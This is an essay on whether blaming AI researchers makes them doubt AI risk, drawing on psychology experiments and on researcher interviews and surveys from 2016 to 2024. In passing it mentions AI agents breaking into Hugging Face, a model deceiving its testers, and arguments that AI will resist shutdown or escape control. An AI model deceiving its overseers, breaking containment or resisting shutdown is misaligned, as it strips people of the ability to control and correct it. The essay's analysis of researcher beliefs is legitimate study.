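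Critics of the warnings have since talked more about motives. Ng describes the latest warnings as a wave of PR. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said AI leaders who talk about doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and put the chance of doomsday at 0 percent (Hong 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). The same suspicion applies to Huang, because Nvidia sells chips that AI developers would buy fewer of if they slowed down. LeCun says many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism. He has also just founded a company, AMI Labs, that is pursuing its own approach to AI.

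LeCun and Ng disagree about how the alleged scheme is supposed to work. Ng thinks AI companies spread fear because it is good publicity, while LeCun thinks it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A company might accept bad publicity in return for rules that keep out smaller rivals, but that motive can't explain why Coxon resigned or why Hinton left Google before speaking freely. Suspicion of motives is a fair reason to distrust an executive who asks to be taken at his word, but it doesn't justify ignoring the argument about planning and shutdown, which anybody can check.

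LeCun also told Forlini that people in the AI companies were apparently "having mental issues". Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at these companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Such distress shows that they believe what they say, but people also become distressed about real dangers, so it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

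Other researchers complain that the charge is moralising or insulting. The OpenAI alignment researcher who objected to the Eichmann comparison made this complaint, as did the forum reader who disliked the tone of the appeal to resign. The complaint is often justified, but it leaves open whether the work is dangerous, and the alignment researcher thought it was. Researchers who dismiss the warnings can be just as rude. In one interview, LeCun called Amodei both "deluded" and "crazy".

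The answers differ in whether they contradict the risk arguments, and most of them don't:

| Answer | Does it deny the risk arguments? | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else would do the work | No | Hinton, a researcher, who calls it an excuse |
| Less careful developers would lead | No, it depends on them | Amodei, a former researcher who runs Anthropic |
| I can do more good inside | No, it depends on them | Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic |
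| Dangerous AI is too far off to work on | Yes, as regards the near future | LeCun (2014 to 2017) and Ng (2015 to 2019), researchers |
| AI has no drive to dominate, and competent engineers can control it | Yes | LeCun, a researcher who now also runs a company |
| Delay costs more lives than it saves | Not necessarily, since it can weigh the risk against the benefits | Andreessen, an investor who also dismisses the risk; Verdon, a physicist and founder; Bostrom, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously |
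| The warnings serve the interests of the people who give them | No, although those who say so usually deny the risk as well | Ng and LeCun, researchers; Huang, an executive |
| The accusers don't understand the technology | No, it only lowers their credibility | LeCun, about the AI companies' grasp of cybersecurity |
| The charge is moralising or insulting | No | An alignment researcher at OpenAI who accepts the risk; forum readers |

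## How being blamed could change what someone believes about risk

Most of the answers researchers give when blamed for capabilities work don't dispute that AI is dangerous, but some researchers deny the danger. People who worry about AI often suspect that these researchers deny it because believing in it would be too painful.

The suspicion is that blame could change an engineer's beliefs about risk by threatening her self-image. She thinks of her work as good, and someone tells her that it may help to kill everyone. She can't easily accept this and still think well of herself, so she decides that the danger isn't real, and the threat goes away.

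Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. The engineer holds three conflicting beliefs: that she is a decent person, that her work makes AI more capable, and that more capable AI could be a catastrophe. She could resolve the conflict by doubting the third belief, resigning, deciding that her accuser is a fool, or adding a fourth belief, such as that somebody worse would take her job. Only doubting the third belief is hardening. Experiments on people who feel judged are therefore useful mainly for showing which of these responses people have.

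### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio has given the fullest first-hand account of how blame could change a researcher's beliefs about risk. In 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said that, and he explained what he had meant in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had worked on AI since 1986, and for most of that time he thought of his research as pure pursuit of knowledge with little bearing on society.

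In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". By his account, human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away at the time, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to be frightening. He also thought that society would benefit greatly long before any danger arrived, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines that would probably look nothing like the current ones.

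LeCun and Ng have given some of the same reasons for dismissing the danger. Bengio found them convincing without anyone blaming him, so a researcher who dismisses the danger after being blamed might have done so anyway.

When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He thought its makers had probably done little beyond using more computing power and more or better data. He was also working on his own method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time left, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

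New evidence changed his mind, and his account doesn't mention anyone reproaching him. He did tell TIME that the experience was like having somebody tell you that you've "been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone", but that person was hypothetical. He and Geoffrey Hinton reached similar conclusions separately.

Bengio's account is better evidence that people are drawn to reassuring arguments about their work than that they end up believing them. He found it painful to question the value of his work, and he writes that human nature inclines people to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. But he changed his mind despite the pain. His case is also unusual, because a researcher who had settled for the reassuring arguments would have had no reason to write such an essay. Bengio was a professor who had never been tempted by industry salaries, and he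 could turn to safety research without giving up his post, whereas an engineer at a frontier company may have much more to lose.

Joep Meindertsma, the founder of Pause AI, had thought about AI safety for seven years before it frightened him. In a published conversation with Ivanov, he says he became frightened only after he saw GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life. He attributes other people's disbelief to dissonance. He says people easily accept a new idea that fits what they already believe, and most resist one that requires them to change their behaviour. He thinks people find the danger easier to accept when they can see something to do about it, such as supporting a pause.

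That last suggestion probably works better for the public than for capabilities researchers, because a pause would put the researchers out of work. Igor Ivanov, the other speaker, is a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. Both men think AI may well be catastrophic, and they admit that they notice the other camp's wishful thinking more easily than their own. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He thinks predicting certain doom is as closed-minded as ridiculing the worry as science fiction.

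### Meat-eaters and the minds of animals

Most people like animals but also eat them. Their position is somewhat like that of an engineer who cares about humanity but works on something that may endanger it. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues tested whether meat-eaters ease this conflict by seeing animals as having lesser minds.

In one study, 66 meat-eating students at an Australian university looked at pictures of a cow and a sheep on grass. One caption said the animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and the other said the animal would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. Students rated from 1 to 7 how far each animal had 15 mental capacities, including pain, fear and planning. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the animal bound for slaughter, although being sent to an abattoir doesn't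 reduce an animal's ability to feel pain.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 959 meat-eaters, using a plan of analysis published in advance, and found the effect again. On average, people rated an animal's mind at 4.81, and at 4.66 if it was bound for slaughter. Both ratings were above the middle of the scale. The standardised effect, which is the average change divided by how much the change varies from person to person, was 0.30, against 0.40 in the original. The drop of 0.15 points is small, since people's ratings of the same animal differed by about a point.

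Another study by Bastian and colleagues is closer to an engineer's situation because it concerned what people were about to do. All 120 participants had agreed that they might have to eat meat, and all wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to taste beef or lamb afterwards and half expected an apple, and both foods were on the table while they wrote. The average rating of an animal's mind fell from 4.31 before the essay to 4.03 after it among those expecting meat, but only from 4.40 to 4.38 among those expecting an apple.

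All participants in this study thought about the same facts and saw the same food, and only those who expected to eat the meat changed their view of the animal. The more participants lowered their rating, the less bad they felt afterwards, as the path requires. But that relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.19, where 0 means none and −1 a perfect one), and Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study. The evidence that doubt follows commitment is therefore weaker than the evidence that reminders of slaughter lower ratings, and the evidence that doubt brings relief is weaker still.

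Eating meat may have a similar effect to expecting to eat it. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status.

The captions and essay questions reminded these people of a harm without calling them responsible for it, so the results show that people adjust a belief to suit what they do even when no one blames them. A blamed engineer presumably has a stronger motive, since she is both reminded of the harm and rebuked for it. She also has more practice at living with a conflict between her beliefs and her work. Bastian and colleagues point out that many meat-eaters feel no conflict over an ordinary steak. Some dismiss the inconsistency as trivial, and many have probably stopped noticing it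 after years of eating meat.

### Resenting the person who refuses

People who feel judged can also turn against the person they think is judging them. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) showed this in four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*. One asked some participants to pick a burglar from a line-up arranged so that the obvious culprit was the only black man, while others watched. Both groups then judged a peer who had refused to choose and called the task offensive. Those who had watched preferred this rebel to a peer who had accused the black suspect. Those who had made that accusation themselves disliked the rebel, largely because they expected him to dislike them.

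Resignations are a natural example of this among AI researchers. Monin (2007) asked what people compare when a friend does something admirable, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen. They might treat her choice as information about what is right, or they might compare their willpower with hers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague could have wondered whether he was right about the danger, or whether he had more courage than she did. The second question would be more likely to make her resent him and less likely to make her think about AI.

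Blame doesn't always cause resentment, even among colleagues. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe research on moral objections at work as conflicting, since some of it suggests that an objection reminds everyone of shared values and earns approval.

*Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) looked for resentment in people who had not been criticized. The 47 meat-eating undergraduates in the study rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than non-vegetarians, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.9 points. Nearly half the students used at least one negative word for vegetarians, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous", and the more condescension a student expected, the more negative the words were (a correlation of −0.52).

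In a second study, with 255 students, Minson and Monin varied only the order of the questions. Half the students considered how vegetarians would judge them and then rated vegetarians, while the other half rated vegetarians first. The first group rated vegetarians less favourably, by 0.17 points out of 7, about a third of the spread in ratings. So people can resent moral criticism they only expect, and an engineer may feel accused by a safety researcher who has never mentioned the engineer's job.

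The same study bears on whether blame changes beliefs, because all the students finished by answering questions about eating meat, such as whether killing animals for food is cruel and whether the vegetarian position has any validity. The students who were harsher about vegetarians defended meat slightly less, with an average of 4.92 against 5.15. If resentment of vegetarians had spread to their views, these students should have defended meat more strongly. The difference was not statistically significant at first, but became so once Minson and Monin allowed for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians.

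They suggest an explanation. All the students had imagined being judged before they answered the questions about meat, but only one group had then had a chance to disparage vegetarians. That group may have already dealt with the threat, while the other group still had to, and did so by defending meat. If this is right, disparaging the accuser can replace denying the accusation. An engineer who tells her husband that the friend who blamed her is a sanctimonious fool may feel better at once, and have less need to persuade herself that AI is harmless.

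Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Within each group, students who judged vegetarians more harshly also tended to be somewhat keener on meat (correlations of 0.25 and 0.19). Disliking the critics and rejecting their view therefore go together, but the correlations don't show that one leads to the other.

People can also repair a damaged opinion of themselves in other ways. In five studies, Yetzer (2023) found that threats to people's view of themselves as moral made them more eager to buy from ethical brands. An engineer might similarly give money to a safety organisation or ask to transfer to a safety team. In *A Cleansing Fire*, Rothschild and Keefer (2017) argue that outrage at somebody else's wrongdoing relieves guilt. They use the example of outrage at working conditions in Foxconn's factories in China, and an engineer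 might direct hers at a rival AI company with worse security. Neither response requires her to doubt that AI is dangerous, and outrage at a rival may even depend on her believing that it is.

### Disliking the remedy

A researcher who feels no guilt could also come to doubt the danger because she dislikes what people want to do about it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people doubt a problem exists when they dislike the remedy attached to it. In three of their four studies, they traced part of Republicans' scepticism about environmental science to the remedies people usually discuss for environmental problems. In one experiment, 22 percent of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming when it came with proposed regulation such as a carbon tax, and 55 percent accepted the same forecast when it came with a free-market solution.

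The fourth study found a similar tendency on the other side of politics, when supporters of gun control considered crime. In *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke Today, 2014), Campbell said the cure "can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people's beliefs about a risk shape their views on policy or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change was correlated with support for climate policy, more strongly among Republicans than among Democrats. They noted that people who doubt the science might oppose the policy for that reason, or might doubt the science because they oppose the policy.

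More recent work is consistent with solution aversion but doesn't test it directly. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Respondents were more favorable to adaptation, such as stricter building codes, than to cutting emissions, and more favorable still when adaptation was described as a response to extreme weather, with no mention of climate change. These differences appeared in beliefs and policy support but not consistently in what people intended to do themselves. Respondents may have been answering different factual questions, since the adaptation questions were about whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse and the emissions questions were about whether people were causing climate change. Party loyalty could also explain the pattern, which was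 strongest among the most committed Republicans.

The remedies for AI risk are severe for a researcher, who may have to give up her job or see her whole field stop. A friend who asks her to resign without blaming her still ties the risk arguments to losing her job, while a stranger who calls her a murderer and asks for nothing threatens only her self-image. Protesters who shout "Quit your job!" do both. If researchers become more sceptical of the risk after hearing them, the demand may be part of the cause, in which case a politer demand would have the same effect.

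### Facts, and a secure opinion of oneself

A large set of experiments suggests that unwelcome evidence can still change people's beliefs. In 2019 the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published five experiments with more than 10,000 participants, in which they corrected false claims on 52 political subjects. They chose subjects on which people had strong loyalties and might respond to a correction by believing the false claim more firmly, but they found no correction that reliably had this effect. On the whole, people moved toward the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side.

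Wood and Porter's result makes it unlikely that arguments about risk push researchers away merely because they are unwelcome. A researcher who learns that a model deceived its testers should become somewhat more worried, just as the participants moved toward the corrections they read. But those corrections were about public matters, such as a politician getting a number wrong, and didn't accuse the reader of anything. The result is strong evidence about how people respond to such corrections, but only weak evidence about how an engineer would respond to being told that she has spent six years doing something terrible.

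Many messages to researchers contain both evidence and blame, and their effects could partly cancel. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. A paper on deceptive models would have raised her estimate to 15 percent, but her friend insults her while sharing it, and she ends up at 12. Anyone who compared only her opinions before and after would see that she had become more worried and conclude that the insult had done no harm, when it had reduced the paper's effect by 3 points.

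If a threat to self-worth causes resistance, securing a person's self-worth first should reduce that resistance. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele tested this in 2000 by having some participants affirm a source of self-worth unrelated to the dispute, then showing them evidence against their views on capital punishment. These participants found the evidence more persuasive than others did. Minson and Monin report that participants in the line-up experiment who had the chance to affirm themselves also resented the rebel less.

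Affirmation differs from flattery. Telling an engineer that she is too clever to work for such a company may only remind her of the accusation. It is also unclear whether every source of self-worth would help. Yetzer argues that a threat to someone's moral self-image needs a moral remedy, so an engineer who feels like a bad person might get little help from remembering that she is a good violinist. Cohen's participants faced evidence against their opinions, not their conduct, and the difference may matter. Still, the experiments give some support to Steven Byrnes's advice to teach patiently and not scold.

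### Which researchers should harden, when, and on what

If blame does change beliefs about risk in this way, it should affect some machine-learning researchers much more than others. Those who see their work as a service to humanity have more to lose from being blamed than those who say they took the job for the money. Those who expect to stay, such as an engineer who has just accepted a four-year package of shares, should change their beliefs more than those about to leave, because in the tasting experiment only people who were about to eat the meat changed their view of the animal.

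How blame affects a researcher's beliefs about risk should depend on when she joined the field. People who entered in 2012 could not have known that strangers would accuse them of risking human extinction, but people who joined a frontier company in 2025 knew about this accusation and presumably arrived with an answer to it.

The effect of blame on a researcher's beliefs may depend most on how she already justifies her work. If she accepts the race argument, that a careful company should develop powerful AI before a careless one does, she can already think well of herself, and her justification requires the danger to be real. Blame should therefore push her less toward doubting the danger than it would a researcher at a company whose leaders dismiss loss of control, or one in a university department, who can't claim to be holding off a worse rival. On this reasoning, Anthropic's staff, whom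 protesters blame in person, have less need to doubt the danger than many researchers who have never been picketed.

The experiments found shifts within a single session, some within minutes. If a rebuke makes a researcher more sceptical of AI risk, the change should therefore appear soon. A change two years later would need another explanation, unless the rebukes had continued. It is unknown whether these shifts last, because the meat-eaters rated the animals only on the day. Bastian and colleagues suspect that repeated discomfort can permanently change how people see animals, and that butchers and farmers may come to view them as relatively mindless. The equivalent in AI would be researchers gradually coming to see the risks as smaller over years in the job. This could also happen to researchers whom nobody blames, in which case the cause would be the work itself.

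The doubt should also fall on particular claims. The students did not deny that farmers send cows to slaughter. They doubted the cow's mental life, which is hard to check and is what makes the slaughter wrong. A researcher under the same pressure should leave well-documented facts alone and doubt the claims that are both uncertain and necessary to the charge:

| Claim | Does the charge depend on it? | How easily can she check it? | Expected hardening |
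|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have improved quickly | Partly | Easily | Little |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No, though it supports the charge | Fairly easily | Little about the event, more about what it means |
| Criminals will misuse AI | Less, since she can blame the criminals | Partly | Little |
| Her own work speeds AI up | Yes | With difficulty | Some |
| Dangerous AI could arrive within a few years | Yes | Hardly at all | A good deal |
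| Advanced AI could escape human control | Yes | Hardly at all | The most |

Solution aversion also predicts that a researcher will more readily accept that a danger is real when the remedy is better security or more research than when it is a pause. Some of what sceptics say fits these predictions. LeCun accepts that the Hugging Face break-in happened and blames badly designed containment. Ng accepts that AI poses cybersecurity risks and calls them engineering problems, which are for engineers to solve. But a sceptic with no motive to play down the risk would say the same things, because people without a motive also disagree most about the claims that are hardest to check.

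The effect is probably modest. If blame moves researchers about as far as captions moved meat-eaters, it might take someone from a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 8 or 9, though the two scales can't be converted exactly. It wouldn't turn a worried researcher into a scornful one in an evening. Bengio's shift toward greater concern, when he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, was far larger than any change in these experiments.

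### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Even if a researcher doubts the danger because doubting it is a relief, her doubt could still be correct. Meat-eaters have a motive to think that prawns feel little, and they may be right. The researcher's motive explains how she came to her view, but it does not determine whether machines could escape control.

However, her motive should change how much weight other people give her word. Suppose a listener thinks the danger is equally likely to be small or large. Among researchers with no motive, 90 percent would call the danger small if it were small, and 30 percent would mistakenly call it small if it were large. Hearing one of them call it small should then raise the listener's confidence that it is small from 50 percent to 75 percent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3).

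If a strong motive led half of the researchers who would have called the danger large to call it small instead, the chance that a researcher calls it small would be 95 percent if it is small and 65 percent if it is large. Hearing a researcher call the danger small would then raise the listener's confidence that it is small to only 59 percent. If the motive swayed everybody, all researchers would call the danger small whatever the truth, and the listener's confidence would stay at 50 percent.

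Confidence never drops below 50 percent in this example unless the motive sways a much larger share of researchers when the danger is real. So a critic can reasonably tell a researcher that her reassurance counts for little because she is paid to build the technology, but he would need separate evidence that real danger makes people more likely to deny it before treating her reassurance as a sign that the danger is large. Her financial motive is a reason to look at her arguments instead of relying on her opinion.

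The same discount applies to the views of people who warn about AI. A safety researcher's salary and standing depend on AI posing some danger. Someone who left a well-paid job over the danger would find it hard to conclude later that it wasn't real, and Bengio, who has staked much of his reputation on his warnings since 2023, would find it awkward to withdraw them. Nearly everyone who studies AI closely has a stake in the answer.

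Motives probably distort beliefs about risk mostly by affecting how long a person keeps looking at the evidence. Bengio began with ChatGPT's mistakes, as someone with a career to protect might, and there were plenty. If he had stopped there, he would have misjudged the system even though he was right about each mistake. His old reasons for calm had always been comforting, and some were sound when the best systems could barely hold a conversation. He gave them up because he kept testing ChatGPT and it did things he hadn't expected to see for decades.

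## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' views of AI risk

If blame hardens researchers, their estimates of the danger should drop after they are blamed, and drop more than those of similar researchers who were not blamed. Showing this would require asking both groups the same questions before and after. The existing surveys and interviews were not designed for that purpose, but one set of interviews recorded what researchers thought before the public argument about shaming them began, and one series of surveys has asked nearly the same questions since 2016.

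### Ninety-seven interviews in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Random selection matters because people who volunteer to discuss AI risk have often made up their minds about it.

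Gates presented each interviewee with two of the arguments for AI risk and asked whether each seemed valid, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The first was that AI systems will fail to do what their designers intended, and the second was that they will resist being shut down. Interviewees were divided on both.

People who rejected the first argument often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal AI development, or would catch it in testing. Others said that nobody would write an objective that led to disaster, that a system could be safe without being perfectly aligned, or that humans are badly aligned with one another too. Interviewees who objected to the second argument mostly said that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought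 humanity faced worse dangers. Another 22 percent of interviewees thought nobody would ever build AI with general human abilities, usually because they saw no sign of it in current progress.

These are much the same objections that LeCun and Ng had been making for years, and they were already common among ordinary researchers before Scott Alexander and Katja Grace published their essays on whether to put social pressure on the field. A researcher who gives one of these reasons today is therefore saying what many would have said without being blamed. To find that researchers' views have hardened, somebody would have to show that more researchers now hold these views, or hold them more stubbornly. A comparison is possible because 83 interviewees let Gates share anonymised transcripts. Anyone could search them for people who felt accused, then put the same two arguments to a new random sample.

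The interviews also changed some minds. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. If none of the 39 people Gates did not ask had changed their minds, the share would be 25 percent. Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 (95 percent) replied. Of those, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

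The 95 percent response rate is good evidence that the conversations left little resentment, because people who are hostile to a subject rarely answer a second email about it. The 51 percent who answered yes are harder to interpret. Gates asked a yes-or-no question, and a researcher who came away thinking the risk arguments were weaker than he had supposed could truthfully have said yes. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who were not interviewed, and some of them would surely have changed their views over the same months.

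Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, credits much of the interviews' success to the interviewer's manner. Gates compares them to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, however good the arguments are. Gates thought it helped to be friendly, know the technical subject and have some standing in the interviewees' community. Gates also expected established researchers to be harder to persuade than students, because they have worked out their views in more detail. The emphasis on manner fits Steven Byrnes's advice to teach patiently, but Gates did all the interviewing, so there was no rude interviewer for comparison.

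Interviewees who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Those who rejected them had, on average, a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. Successful researchers have more of a career to defend, so this pattern counts against the simplest explanation of motives, that the people with the most to lose deny the danger most. Successful researchers may have felt secure enough to acknowledge the danger, or may have heard the arguments more often. Gates checked many such relationships without correcting for the number, so some of them will have arisen by chance.

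### What readers liked and disliked

Gates and a colleague also ran a small pilot study of written introductions to AI safety. They gave the same eight introductions to about 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one.

The readers liked texts written by machine-learning researchers for their peers. Their favourite was the opening of a series by Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change as they get larger. They gave the lowest marks to Ajeya Cotra's essay on why modern AI could be hard to align and to a recorded talk on power-seeking AI that Joe Carlsmith gave before he joined Anthropic. In their comments, several asked for empirical evidence and for more from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

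All of these texts explained a danger, and none of the recurring complaints was about being accused of causing it. Readers who object to an emphasis on fear might plausibly object more to a text that held them responsible, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't measure whether any text changed readers' beliefs, as someone pointed out when the results appeared. The same person noted that the two least popular texts were probably the most direct about extinction. A gentler text might persuade more people, but of something less alarming. All the readers read the texts in the same order, so the earlier ones may also have affected reactions to the later ones.

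### Knowing the arguments and doubting them

Some researchers could be dismissing the danger because they are unfamiliar with the subject, rather than in reaction to blame. Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field drew from objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

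The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave more priority to safety. Of all respondents, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, apparently because they think the danger is real but that other people exaggerate it.

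Field also asked how well respondents knew some AI safety terms. 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the shutdown argument, or had heard only the name. Among those who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 percent thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the subject well.

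Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but overstates the correlation by calling it strong. The largest relevant correlation, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that people can always switch AI off, is 0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best-known of the safety terms, had correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 with these beliefs, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

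Some of the correlation probably arises because people who are already concerned about AI learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work. They know the terms because they work on AI risk, and they disagreed much more strongly than the other respondents that the risks are overstated (averaging 1.57 on the five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry). Ten such researchers in a sample of 111 can produce a modest correlation on their own.

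There is little sign that blame has made researchers stop listening on a large scale. Byrnes expects blame to have this effect, and if it did, a survey a year later would find researchers both unconcerned and uninformed, so their ignorance could itself be a form of hardening. In early 2022, however, 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and in Field's sample, 67 percent knew at least a little about it. The two groups differ, and Field's includes safety researchers, but awareness would probably not have grown if researchers had largely stopped listening.

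A small experiment in Field's survey offers its best chance of detecting hardening. Each participant rated the statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were an essay on AI's dangers by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Russell's essay was the most convincing to its readers. Participants were slightly more worried on average after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

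Field suggests that people "may both be defensive and find it challenging updating their beliefs". That is possible, but the sample was too small to tell, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the difference between two texts would have to be about twice the effect that reminders of slaughter had on meat-eaters' views of animals to be distinguishable from chance. None of the texts blamed the reader, so the result is about resistance to alarming arguments, not to accusations.

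The participants' comments are at least compatible with solution aversion. When Field asked what was implausible about the text, one person complained that the United States was "imposing restrictions on AI development" while enemy nations were overtaking it, which is an objection to a policy rather than to the argument. In the other comments Field selected, participants attacked the evidence, and one called a text "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

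### The same questions from 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The series is therefore the best available way to test how researchers' views changed over time. If blame makes researchers more resistant to concerns about AI risk, their estimates of the danger should fall as blame spreads.

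Two of the survey questions matter most here. One is when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the results of the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The older figures come from the same article and from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where Grace defends the survey's methods.

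| When researchers answered | Conferences and journals sampled | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar | Blame by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 5% (a related question) | Public warnings about the technology, not its researchers |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 2059 | At least 5% | The first essays on whether to shame researchers |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 5% | Soares's *Request* and Miller's essay on a moral backlash |
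| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 10% | Complaints about 80,000 Hours' job board |
| Since then | No new round | | | Blocked doors, hunger strikes, Coxon's resignation |

Researchers' estimates of when machine intelligence will arrive are the strongest evidence here against the idea that blame hardened their views. A researcher who wanted to avoid blame could have kept predicting a distant date, as Ng used to do. But between 2022 and the end of 2024, as public argument about blame grew, the typical estimate moved 17 years closer. ChatGPT came out in that period and gave everyone a good reason to revise, so the figures can't show that blame had no effect, though they do show that any effect was small compared with that of the evidence.

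Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe also rose, but only a little, and by less than the doubling of the median suggests. Many respondents answer 5 or 10 percent, so a small change in the share who give at least 10 percent can move the median from 5 to 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. At the end of 2024 the figure was 51 percent for three versions of the question combined. The average answer to the main version rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

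Even a clear rise in the average risk estimate wouldn't prove that nobody hardened, because the average reflects every change in researchers' opinions and in who belongs to the field. Suppose 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 16 percent on average. Blame leads 100 of them to lower their estimates by 9 points each, which brings the average down to 15.1 percent. Then 500 newcomers with an average estimate of 20 percent join the field. The next survey finds an average of about 16.7 percent, slightly higher than before, although a tenth of the original researchers have hardened sharply. Newcomers could have had this effect in practice, since the field has grown quickly and people who chose it after ChatGPT knew what its critics were saying.

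Even without newcomers, a fall of 0.9 points would probably go unnoticed. If answers typically differ from the average by about 20 points, and about 1,400 people answer in each round, chance alone could make two rounds differ by 1.5 points. The average could therefore look flat despite some hardening, and it could fall for other reasons, such as good news about controlling AI systems. A sudden large fall soon after a wave of accusations would be much stronger evidence of hardening, but the series contains none.

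### Who answers, and who doesn't

The response rate was 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. If the people who stopped answering were mostly sceptics, estimates of risk would rise even if nobody changed their mind. As an extreme case, suppose that 15 of every 100 researchers invited in 2023 replied, and six of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If five of the other nine were too annoyed to answer the following year, the share of worried researchers would rise from 40 to 60 percent. The surveys miss angry researchers who delete the invitation, and those are the people a study of hardening needs to find.

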